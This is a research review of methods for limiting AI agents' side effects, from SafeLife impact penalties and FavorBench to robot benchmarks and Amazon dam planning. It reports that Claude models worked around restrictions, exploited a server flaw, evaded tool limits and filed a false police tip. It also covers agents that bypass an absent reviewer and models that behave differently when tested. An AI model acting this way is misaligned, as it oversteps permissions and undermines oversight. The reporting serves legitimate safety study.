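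The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green cells don't affect its reward, but they determine its side-effect score. The scoring program compares where the green cells are at the end with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. The score is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other, so 0 is perfect. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

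In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, and usually another 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty in place. They compared the AUP agent with an unpenalized agent and with one that lost reward whenever a cell differed from its starting value.

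| Task | Side effects with AUP, compared with no penalty | Reward with AUP, compared with no penalty | Simple state-change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 27.8% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
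| Create cells while new ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks because nothing moved unless the agent moved it, so counting differences from the start came close to the hidden score. In the fourth task, new cells kept appearing, and the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically. A valley is more like the fourth task, because rivers shift and people build things whatever the agent does. AUP's result on that task is therefore the most relevant of the four, though its agent still caused 39% of the damage.

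Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that an agent must perform somewhat worse on its task to avoid side effects, but the agent penalized for side effects sometimes earned more reward than the unpenalized one. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped it learn. A planner that can already find the dam that maximizes its reward probably wouldn't benefit in this way.

The agents were usually tested on the same eight levels where they had trained. In a further experiment on the first task, every episode used a new level. The best trade-off there reduced the side-effect score by about 22%, from 5.04 without a penalty to 3.95, for almost the same reward. The standard version achieved a reduction of about 48% on eight familiar levels. An agent planning a dam always faces a new valley, and it can't practise by flooding it. AUP also does nothing to prevent serious mistakes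 during the millions of steps in which the agent is still learning.

### How the SafeLife agent stopped moving

Formal arguments suggest that the range of useful penalty weights (λ) can be narrow. Turner and colleagues tried four values of λ on the first task. Dividing the side-effect score by the reward gives the damage the agent did per point earned.

| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score | Side effects per point of reward |
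|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | – |

With a side-effect penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the agent kept 98% of the reward with about half the side effects. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced its reward by about three fifths, and at 5 it stood still. The larger weights reduced total damage only because the agent did less, and it did more damage per point of reward than at 0.1. If a council raised the penalty weight in its dam planner to protect the village, it might get a smaller project that did at least as much damage for its size.

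(The 0.1 setting left about half of the side effects here but only 27.8% in the main comparison on the same task. The two experiments used separate sets of levels, so a single percentage from SafeLife shouldn't carry much weight.)

Adding auxiliary goals unexpectedly lowered the agent's score, from 30.9 with one goal to 29.6 with two, 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. In the small grid worlds, more goals had reduced side effects without hurting performance on the task. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. It may arise because an accurate value is hard to learn for each goal. If so, a council that listed farming, the road, the fishery and the water supply as auxiliary goals would need good estimates for all four.

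### Adjusting the penalty weight after each outcome

With a language model as the agent, designers rarely have reliable Q-values, but they can ask other models for an opinion. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), William Overman and Mohsen Bayati replace AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that gives an action a number. The agent rates each available action by its own standard, U, and picks the action with the highest value of

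U(a) − λ × Σᵢ | qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀) |

Here qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is a cautious default such as doing nothing. As in AUP, gains count as well as losses, so the town's new water supply would add to a dam's penalty if an overseer scored it.

The larger change is that nobody has to choose λ. After each action the system observes a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1, and updates the weight:

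new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

α is the rate of harm people will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel one violation, which is how the system settles at about one violation in ten.

Overman and Bayati tested this on *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text game in which the player chooses among about five actions at a time. The agent was Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The overseers were five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, one each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and a violation counted only if the agent could have avoided it. They ran each setting ten times, for 100 steps per run.

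| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The penalty roughly halved violations at the 10% target and reduced the reward by about 9%, a drop well within the variation between runs. The 5% target reduced the reward considerably more. The experiment used separate calls to Sonnet to count the violations for each action before the agent chose, and picked the default from those counts. The system therefore already had good estimates of which actions were harmful, which planners usually lack when they are considering a dam.

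The method comes with a proof that holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent has chosen. If λ starts at 0, then after n decisions

average loss ≤ α + (λ* / η + 1) / n

where λ* is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. Suppose λ* is 1, with η and α as before. The guarantee is then 11% after 1,100 decisions and 21% after 100. After six decisions, one for each dam on the invented river, it is over 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Delay weakens it further. If a loss can take D decisions to appear, the bound rises by D/n, and a fishery may take decades to decline.

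Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the default has to be harmless, that real feedback is often sparse or comes from a fallible judge, and that the method is better at controlling long-run rates than preventing rare catastrophes. All of these limits apply to construction. Leaving the town without water isn't a harmless default, and a council can't accept a target rate of one flooded village per ten projects. The method seems better suited to the many small decisions in running a water system, such as when to adjust a valve, where feedback is quick and mistakes do little harm.

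### Favours that harm people who are absent

The agent in the text game acts alone, but *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies what happens when one agent helps another at the expense of a third party. Its test, FavorBench, uses small software projects in which two language-model agents each own some of the files. An agent that needs a change to a file it doesn't own must ask a reviewer, who approves only harmless changes. After two warm-up tasks the reviewer becomes unavailable, but the file's owner can still make the change directly, which the researchers call a favour.

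Other teams' services depend on the files the agent changes, but those teams aren't there to object. In "trap" tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, although a safe alternative always exists. To decide whether the change caused the harm, the researchers undo it and check whether the broken service works again. This clearly isolates the cause, but only because files can be restored exactly. The same test isn't possible for a reservoir that displaced a village, because nobody can drain it, restore the village and see whether the families' incomes recover.

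Across four models, at least one favour occurred in 58.8% of runs, and 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks did harm. The harmful share differed widely between models, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at no more than 1.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash reaching 75.2% in one set of runs. Owners who didn't do the favour rarely refused outright, and usually endorsed the change without making it or took no action.

Choudhury and colleagues then tested several remedies on one model, GPT-6 Luna, with 200 trap tasks for each. One penalised favours that harmed the absent team. Another gave automatic feedback about what had broken, either by listing recently edited files or by identifying the exact change responsible. Multiplying the first two columns below gives the share of all tasks that ended in a harmful favour.

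| Remedy | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour | Tasks the requester completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% | 70.5% |
| List of edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% | 83.0% |
| Exact cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the share of tasks with a harmful favour, but partly because agents cooperated less, and the requesting agent finished fewer of its tasks. Telling agents exactly what they had broken reduced harm about as much and raised completion. The test used one model in an artificial workplace, so a difference as small as 17% against 18% means little. Still, feedback seems the better tool where agents can learn from an early mistake, which is less true of dam building, where the first mistake may destroy a village.

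Rules also helped if they applied to the agents doing the favours. When the instructions told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, owners saw those requests in a shared channel and still did favours on 61% of tasks. When the instructions told agents to change only what their own task required, the favours stopped, but the requester couldn't finish while the reviewer was away. For a construction project, this suggests limiting what each contractor's agent may change, as well as whom it must ask, and having a second reviewer.

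### Labelling actions that nobody can undo

A penalty may be unnecessary if an agent asks before doing anything irreversible. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces EffectWorld, a simulated office where every software tool is labelled as computing something, reading the current state, changing it in a correctable way, or doing something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients will have read it. The agent must read the current state before changing it and get the user's confirmation before an irreversible action. A program can check that the agent followed both rules by replaying the record of what it did.

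Before training, a small language model deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times in the main test. Training raised its task success from 53% to 99%, but the habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to tools it hadn't seen. Kovalenko and Redchych found that a model trained without seeing the labels tied this habit to particular tool names, and showing it the labels helped only a little.

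Labels like these would suit a command that closes a reservoir's gates. They are less useful for choosing a design, because "build dam" is irreversible for both Dam A and Dam B. The agent would ask before building either one, and the council wouldn't learn from the label that one of them floods a village.

Even reading can have side effects. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with 60 short stories in which the agent can travel back in time once, but can't change anything it has already read about. In one story, a dance will fail unless somebody loads a golden dragon head onto a van. An agent that looks at a photo showing the head left behind can no longer go back and load it. In the 30 stories with such a trap, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of episodes, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and DeepSeek Flash in 4%. Sonnet and Luna played almost perfectly when reading was harmless.

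When every record carried a reminder that reading it could rule out some changes, the rate fell to 1% for Sonnet and 6% for Luna, even though the reminder didn't say which record to avoid. The models could apparently work out the consequence once prompted to look for it. Outside time-travel scenarios, surveying a valley can also change it, for instance if news of the survey leads people to sell their land. A checklist question at each step of a plan is an easy precaution, but it only helps with effects the planner can infer.

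### Unintended actions on real websites

Some evidence comes from outside simulated worlds. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

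Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. A spam filter, rather than any caution by the agent, kept the tip from reaching the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The false tip was a side effect because the task didn't require it and nobody wanted it.

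Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing its training to reduce this. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. These cases show that agents cause side effects on systems other people depend on, but not how often, because the company described selected examples and not a share of all runs. They also provide no evidence on whether any remedy works.

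Rates from controlled tests may not match rates in real use either. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or incorrect purpose of the test shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. So a harm rate of 24% in FavorBench could be higher or lower than the rate in a real workplace, and the comparison between remedies is probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

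### Simulated cities and factories

City-building games seem like the natural next step. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 language models as forecasters using Micropolis, the open-source release of the original SimCity. They ran 15 cities with no mayor, paused each one after 20 and 30 game years, and asked the models about the next three to ten years. They then replayed each city 1,000 times from the same point with different random events to estimate the true probability of every outcome.

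A city with no mayor is close to an inaction baseline, so this tests half of what an impact penalty needs. The results were mixed. For quantities such as pollution and traffic, only 11 of the 24 models did better than simply assuming that a city would change as much as the other cities had. Errors grew by almost 80% between the three-year and ten-year forecasts. Every model overestimated rare events, with average forecasts between 5% and 30% for events whose true probability averaged 1.5%. (Lee and colleagues asked for the lowest available reasoning settings, so the same models might do better with more time to think.)

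Overestimating the chance of a disaster doesn't necessarily distort a penalty. If an agent puts the chance of a flood at 15% both with and without a project, it still calculates no impact. The agent needs to predict the difference the project makes, which the city test couldn't measure because it had no projects. In a separate disease simulator, Lee and colleagues asked for forecasts after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without a vaccine, however, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations. A dam planner would probably do better with an engineer's model of the river than with a language model's own forecast.

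Other simulations let agents build or govern. In *CityPlanner* (2026), an agent submits a spatial plan, and a task-specific program checks and scores it. *Factorio Learning Environment* (2025) gives agents a factory-building game. *SimCity* (2025) simulates an economy in which language models act as households, firms, a central bank and a government, but its creators warn that they haven't calibrated it with real data and that it doesn't predict reality. None of these appears to have been used to test an impact penalty. Such a test would be fairly easy, since researchers could run one copy of the city with the agent building in it and another without the agent.

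A simulated planning test would measure only the side effects that its designers had programmed. SafeLife's designers decided that green cells mattered, and FavorBench's designers wrote the tests that detected broken services. If the designers of a simulated valley didn't know that its fish migrate, an agent could get a perfect side-effect score for a dam that would empty the real river of fish.

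## Robot experiments on disturbing the surroundings

Researchers can measure a kitchen robot's side effects simply by checking whether it has moved things that its task didn't require it to move. They don't have to choose which objects matter, whereas SafeLife's designers chose green cells. Most of the robots in these tests are simulated, but they have arms that bump into furniture and cameras that show only part of a room.

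### Learning the task before the penalty

In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot to find an object, pick it up and carry it somewhere else. In one example, the robot took a pot from the stove to the dining table and pushed a coffee maker and a toaster off the counter on the way, which was a success by the usual standard. The robot succeeded by that standard in 82.7% of attempts in unfamiliar rooms, but it succeeded without disturbing anything else in only 35.5%.

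To discourage this, Ni and colleagues changed the reward at each step t to

new reward = task reward + λ × (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)

where dₜ is the total distance of all the other objects from where they started. If the robot pushes a toaster one metre, it loses λ points, and if it puts the toaster back, it regains them. The baseline is therefore the starting state, which works here because nothing in the simulated room moves unless the robot moves it.

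The results depended heavily on when the penalty began. Every version below had the same amount of training.

| Training | Success | Success without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Penalty added after the robot had learned the task | 80.1% | 46.5% |

An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 points, each attempt loses an average of 3 points for disturbance, and stopping early earns 0. A robot that is new to the task and succeeds in 1 of 20 attempts averages 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 points, so it learns to stop early. A robot that already succeeds 80% of the time averages 8 − 3 = 5 points, so continuing scores better than stopping, and disturbing less raises the score further.

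In 16 of the 20 training runs that used the penalty from the start, the robot ended up succeeding less than 10% of the time. These failed robots behaved much like the beginner. They picked up the object in 94.1% of attempts, which earned a bonus, and then ended the attempt about seven steps later, although they had up to 200 steps.

Both penalized versions used λ = 15, so the penalty weight wasn't too high for the task. An idle agent may have stopped exploring too early, so its idleness is weak evidence that a designer should lower λ. Early stopping could also explain some of the idleness in SafeLife at high penalty weights. Ni and colleagues also tried an algorithm that sets a limit on disturbance and adjusts the weight automatically. It succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with a low starting weight and in none with a high one.

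Even with the best training order, about 42% of the successful attempts still moved something, compared with 57% without a penalty. Most of the remaining disturbance was small, since the robot succeeded in about 80% of attempts when moving up to two objects counted as acceptable. In about 5% of attempts, it moved an object out of the way and later put it back, which the penalty allows.

The measure also counts every object equally. Pushing a wooden spoon one metre counts as much as pushing a coffee maker the same distance. A penalty on hectares of flooded land has the same flaw, because it treats all land alike. The robot learned its task by knocking things over freely in a simulation, where this does no harm.

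### Newer robots in cluttered rooms

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They succeed more often on simple tasks, but they still disturb things. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks. Fifteen of the tested systems succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop tasks, but 18–28% of their attempts were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 2021 results, because the rules also cover excessive force, unstable grips and a robot hitting itself.

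Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, used a stricter definition of harmful contact. They counted a collision if the robot moved a bystander object by more than 1 cm, turned it by more than about 6 degrees, or kept pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. This definition ignores the light touches that are unavoidable in a crowded cupboard. They placed 6 to 15 obstacles where the robot's arm would normally move, so it had to go around them.

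The most successful of the three models completed 70% of tasks in clear scenes and 61% in cluttered ones. Clutter lowered success for all three and increased collisions. Half of the 16,000 training examples showed cluttered scenes, and the planner that produced them was designed to avoid collisions. Training on careful examples therefore didn't reliably prevent collisions. A dam planner trained on well-designed projects might have the same problem in a valley more crowded than the ones in its examples.

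*ShieldVLA* (2026) proposes an alternative to penalty-based training, which it describes as often leaving some violations or making robots too cautious. Its method estimates from camera images whether the robot is still in a region where it can stay safe. Training rewards only the task inside that region, and rewards getting back to safety near its edge. In five sets of tests, this reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, an earlier method, and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

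This approach suits harms that nobody would accept in exchange for a better result, such as flooding a village. But somebody still has to define what is unsafe. ShieldVLA uses a vision-language model (a language model that can also interpret images) to score scenes against written criteria. A dam planner trained this way would protect the village only if the criteria or the model's judgment counted flooding it as unsafe.

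A robot can also have a separate safety layer that corrects each movement just before the robot makes it. *VLSA* (2025) warns that a simple version may treat objects the robot needs as obstacles, which would prevent the robot from doing its task. Impact penalties cause the same problem for an agent planning a dam when they count the town's new water supply as damage.

### When robots cause harm only together

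Some harms arise only when several robots act at once. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor may not bother anyone, but three of them can block human workers. Penalizing each robot for its own effects would not prevent this if each is harmless alone.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide such a harm between the robots as follows:

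1. Each robot plans its own task without considering side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty, R, for all the plans together.
3. A second program divides R into an individual penalty for each robot.
4. Each robot plans again, putting its task first and its share of the harm second, as in the ranked objectives with slack.

The third step depends on what each robot could have done differently while the others did the same as before. If R_max is the highest possible joint penalty and Rᵢ is the lowest that robot i could have brought about by itself, then

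bᵢ = ½ × (R_max + R − Rᵢ)

robot i's share = R × bᵢ / (the sum of b over all robots)

(The published formula also includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose two robots block a corridor and incur a joint penalty of 8, out of a maximum of 10. With a smaller shelf, the first robot could have reduced the penalty to 2, while the second could have reduced it only to 6. Then b is 8 for the first robot and 6 for the second, and their shares of the penalty are about 4.6 and 3.4. These shares add up to 8, so the division counts all of the harm exactly once.

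Blame varies less between the robots than the amount of harm each could have prevented. The first robot could have prevented three times as much harm as the second, but it gets only about a third more blame. Even a robot that could have prevented no harm gets some blame, because R_max is part of every robot's b.

The method varies only the features that cause the harm. In the corridor, the program works out what would have happened if the robot had carried a smaller shelf. Varying unrelated features could lead it to assign blame for the wrong reason.

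Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested this on two TurtleBots, small wheeled robots, making deliveries on an indoor floor. The robots represented underwater robots carrying chemical samples past coral. Certain places on the map counted as harmful, and the layout prevented the robots from avoiding all of them.

| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 40.3% |
| Standard credit assignment ("difference reward") | 38.9% |
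| "Considerate" reward | 46.8% |
| Blame assignment | 10.3% |

The considerate reward combines each robot's own task with a term for the harm to others. It did worse than no mitigation. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to the small number of robots, which lowered the joint penalty and so made each robot less cautious. Results for each method varied by about 5 to 7 percentage points, so blame assignment's advantage is clear, but the other differences may not be meaningful.

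The test shows that physical robots can follow the revised plans. Because the monitor already had the location and severity of each harmful place, the test doesn't show that the robots can discover a side effect with their own sensors.

The same division could help with the six dams on the invented river, where each new dam appears to do less harm because fewer fish are left for it to stop. Removing any one of the six would help equally, so blame assignment gives each dam, including the sixth, an equal share of the total loss of about 74%, or roughly 12 percentage points.

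However, the method assumes that each robot causes almost no harm alone, which isn't true of a dam. It also assumes everyone can plan again after learning their share. If the towns build decades apart, the first five dams already exist when the sixth town makes its plan. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. For 100 simulated robots, the basic method took about four minutes in the underwater task and nearly three and a half hours in a kitchen task.

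### Changing the surroundings

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, tested how well people can prevent side effects by changing a robot's surroundings. They calculated the value of a change as the reduction in the side-effect penalty minus its cost.

In one simulation, a robot pushed a box over a rug. Its map didn't include the rug, so its planning didn't account for dirtying it. A person could make any of 24 changes to the room, such as covering or removing the rug, moving a vase, or blocking off an area. A program standing in for the person found a change that prevented the side effects after seeing at most five examples of the robot's route. Covering the rug didn't alter the route, because the route depended only on what the robot's map included.

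Disapproving of individual actions worked less well, even with 500 pieces of feedback. Unless the robot learned to generalise from the feedback, it replaced a disapproved action with another that was just as bad or worse.

Changes to the surroundings become more valuable as more agents use the same place. In a driving simulation, a car that went fast through a shallow pothole caused 2 points of harm, and filling the pothole carried a penalty of 2 points. The repair breaks even for one such car, but for ten it prevents 20 points of harm for the same penalty. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested up to 300 cars and found that the reduction in harm grew with the number.

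They also surveyed people about minor side effects and analysed 180 responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car.

| Question | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.7% (water sprayed on a wall) | 87.8% (bumpy ride over potholes), 57.2% (hard braking) |
| Would help to reduce it | 74.5% (protective sheet) | 92.5% (pothole sensor) |
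| Of those, would pay for it | 64.4% ($10) | 62.0% ($50) |

Multiplying the last two rows shows that about 48% of all respondents said they would buy the sheet and 57% said they would buy the sensor. The purchases were hypothetical, so real sales might be lower. The sensor limits the car's speed, so it is arguably a change to the car rather than the road.

Respondents were much less tolerant of hard braking than of a bumpy ride, even though neither was meant to be dangerous. About a third of those asked about the household robot said they might trust it less if the problem continued, so people who accept a side effect once may not accept it every day.

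The respondents all imagined themselves as users, so their tolerance is weak evidence of how people would feel if they suffered the damage without the benefits, like the villagers. The formula also doesn't determine who should pay for a change. Some changes to a valley have side effects of their own. Raising the valley road above a reservoir might save the route to market but bury a field, and the formula wouldn't account for this unless someone included the field in the cost.

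### Safe steps in the wrong order

Comparing a room before and after a task can miss harm that happens in between. In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate. The plate is clean at the end, but it was dirty when the robot put the apple on it. They therefore tie each safety condition to a particular action. The robot must meet some conditions before the action, such as cleaning the plate before using it, and others afterwards, such as turning off the stove.

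The test has 161 simulated household scenes with 388 safety risks. Some risks become visible only during the task, such as when the robot opens a cupboard and finds a dirty plate. A vision-language model chooses each step from 18 basic actions, such as opening or closing something. Even with a general reminder to consider safety, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% safely, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78.8% but only 42.5% safely.

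Lu and colleagues then told the models to list the hazards before planning. Gemini's safe completions rose to 52.5% of tasks. GPT-4o's safe completions stayed at 33.8%, while its unsafe completions fell from 47.5% to 20%, reducing its total completions to 53.8%. Lu and colleagues regard this as a trade-off between safety and usefulness. For a construction project, that would be a good trade if the agent stopped before doing damage, but the completion figures don't show how much damage the unfinished attempts caused.

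The models' main difficulty was noticing the hazards. When Lu and colleagues gave them the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o completed 67.5% of tasks safely, twice as many as without the conditions. A council that tells its AI dam planner about the fishery might see a similar improvement, but only for harms that someone already knows about.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *SAFERELBENCH* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in 507 simulated household tasks. In about half, the danger came from how objects were arranged, with one on, inside or close to another. A robot that moves a table before taking the vase off it may break the vase, although both steps are harmless in the other order. The other tasks had different safety risks and served as a comparison. The table averages the results for the three kinds of arrangement and for their comparison tasks.

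| Model | Completed, risky arrangement | Completed safely | Completed, comparison task | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 40% | 93% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 27% | 93% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 39% | 94% | 75% |

All three did worse when the arrangement created the risk, but the averages hide an exception. When one object was inside another, GPT-5.4 completed 34% of tasks safely, compared with only 3% of the comparison tasks, which had difficult risks of their own. The effect is clearer for objects resting on others, where its safe completions fell from 93% to 49%. (Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, have come out since, so these scores don't show the best that robots can do now.)

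A separate checker might detect hazards that the planner misses. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge from a photo whether a proposed action is risky. For example, watering a plant is normally harmless, but not if there is a power strip underneath. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged most of the risky actions, but also 83.3% of the harmless ones. In a direct comparison, people judged 85.6% of cases correctly, GPT-5.1 judged 55.5% correctly, and Choi and colleagues' own small models were at about chance level, with 50.5%.

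To be useful to a planner, a checker has to identify the hazard correctly without objecting to nearly everything. When Choi and colleagues told planning models the right type of risk and its exact source, the models chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time. This fell to 58.6% when the source was wrong and to 28.4% when both were wrong. Telling a planner which fish can't get past a dam would therefore probably help more than telling it that the dam is "environmentally risky".

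Choi and colleagues tested their checker on photos of real rooms and in simulated tasks, but not on a physical robot. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 safety tests for agents and found that most of those for robots still used household simulators. Only 5 of the 40, across all kinds of agents, used live systems or real software tools in isolated copies of a computer system. They also found that tests with more realistic settings tended to report more unsafe behaviour. Simulated kitchens may therefore make robots look safer than they would be in real ones, where people also walk about and move things.

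### From kitchens to construction sites

None of these experiments used a construction machine, soil or a buried pipe, and their measures of side effects would need to change for an excavator. An excavator is meant to move earth, so a penalty on everything it moves would mostly penalize its intended work. A limit on force wouldn't help much either, because digging takes far more than the 10 newtons that counted as a collision with furniture.

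Buried pipes and cables are also invisible to a camera. Ni and colleagues measured displacement instead of every collision partly because their robot was unlikely to learn about effects it couldn't see. Choi and colleagues warn that their checker can miss a lit stove outside the picture. An excavator that relied only on cameras would have this problem with every buried pipe on the site, and might not detect a broken water pipe until water entered the trench.

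Rules about the order of steps would transfer more easily. Just as the kitchen robot has to clean the plate before using it, an excavator could be required to confirm the position of buried cables before digging and to refill the trench afterwards.

Several machines could also cause damage together. Suppose one digs a trench beside a gas pipe while another unloads gravel on the ground above the pipe. The pipe might survive either activity alone, but break when it loses support on one side and bears extra weight on top. Blame assignment could divide the penalty between the two machines and lead one of them to change its plan. But the monitor would need the pipe's location, and an old map might be off by two metres.

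## Computer-aided planning of dams, roads and power grids

Researchers already use software to compare sites for real dams, lay out roads in real settlements and run simulated power grids. People name each harm they want to limit, and the program either minimizes it or sets a limit that no plan may break, rather than penalizing change in general as impact penalties do. Researchers wanted impact penalties partly because nobody can list every harm. Even with an incomplete list, though, planners have compared hundreds of dams across a whole river basin, a far larger problem than any used to test impact penalties.

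### Choosing among 509 dams

Flecker, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion*, studied the Amazon basin, which had 158 dams operating or under construction and another 351 at the proposal stage. For any set of these dams, they estimated the generating capacity and five harms:

- the loss of connected river, which fish and boats need
- the sediment that reservoirs trap before it can build up and fertilize floodplains
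- the share of the yearly flow that reservoirs hold back
- the threat to fish diversity
- the greenhouse gases that reservoirs give off

There are 2⁵⁰⁹ possible sets, or about 10¹⁵³, so no computer can check them one by one. *Reducing greenhouse gas emissions of Amazon hydropower with strategic dam planning* (Almeida, Shi and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, explains how to avoid this when comparing sets only on capacity and emissions. Suppose one set of dams provides 20,000 megawatts and emits 90 kg of greenhouse gases per megawatt-hour. It beats a set that provides the same capacity at 100 kg. It doesn't beat a set that provides 18,000 megawatts at 85 kg, which has less capacity but lower emissions. The sets that no other set beats make up the Pareto frontier, the list of best available trade-offs.

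The program finds the frontier by working down the river:

1. It treats the river as a tree, in which possible dam sites separate one stretch from the next.
2. For each upstream branch, it lists the possible sets of dams and deletes every set that another one beats.
3. Where two branches meet, it combines the remaining sets, with and without a dam at the end of each branch, and deletes the beaten ones again.
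4. It repeats this until it reaches the river mouth.

Deleting sets early is safe here because Almeida and colleagues assume that one reservoir's emissions don't depend on the others. A partial set with less capacity and more emissions than another can't become the better choice further downstream. For the 351 proposed dams, the program found all 83,108 unbeaten sets in under nine minutes. Flecker and colleagues used a faster version for their six measures. It may miss some unbeaten sets, but it always finds a set within a chosen margin of each one.

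This method needs no penalty weight. In the invented valley, when the project caused 13.25 points of change whichever dam the agent built, no value of λ made the agent choose Dam B. But Dam A delivers 12 points of benefit for 20 points of change, and Dam B delivers 9 for 16. Neither dam is better on both measures, so both are on the frontier and the council can choose Dam B.

Someone still has to choose among the unbeaten sets of dams, which can differ a great deal. For a target of 80,000 megawatts, Flecker and colleagues found about 30 such sets, and one that kept one harm low could do very badly on another.

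### Why the least harmful next dam can be a mistake

A planner who always builds the least harmful dam available can still end up with a poor set. Suppose a region needs three dams of equal size and wants to keep as much river as possible open to fish that swim up from the sea. Three small streams have one site each, and a dam on any of them closes 20 km. A northern river has three sites, one above another, where a dam would close 35, 40 or 45 km. The planner would put one dam on each stream and close 60 km in total, but putting all three on the northern river would close only 45 km, because the lowest dam already blocks the river above it.

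If the planner chooses one dam at a time, each small stream looks better than any northern site, so it dams all three and closes 60 km. Three dams on the northern river would close only 45 km, because the lowest dam already closes everything above it. The planner never finds this plan because the northern river's advantage appears only after the first dam there. An agent with an impact penalty would make the same mistake if people asked it for one dam at a time.

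Nobody planned the Amazon's existing dams by this rule, so their history isn't a clean test of it. Flecker and colleagues note that planners usually choose dams on energy and economic grounds and assess the environmental effects later, for individual dams. Still, the history shows how much damage a few badly placed dams can do. Between 1914 and 2012, dams reduced the connectivity of the river network by less than 10%. Then builders completed two large dams on the Madeira River and one on the Xingu, and fragmentation rose by nearly 40% within a decade. According to the model, coordinated planning could have provided up to four times as much hydropower with no more loss of connectivity than today.

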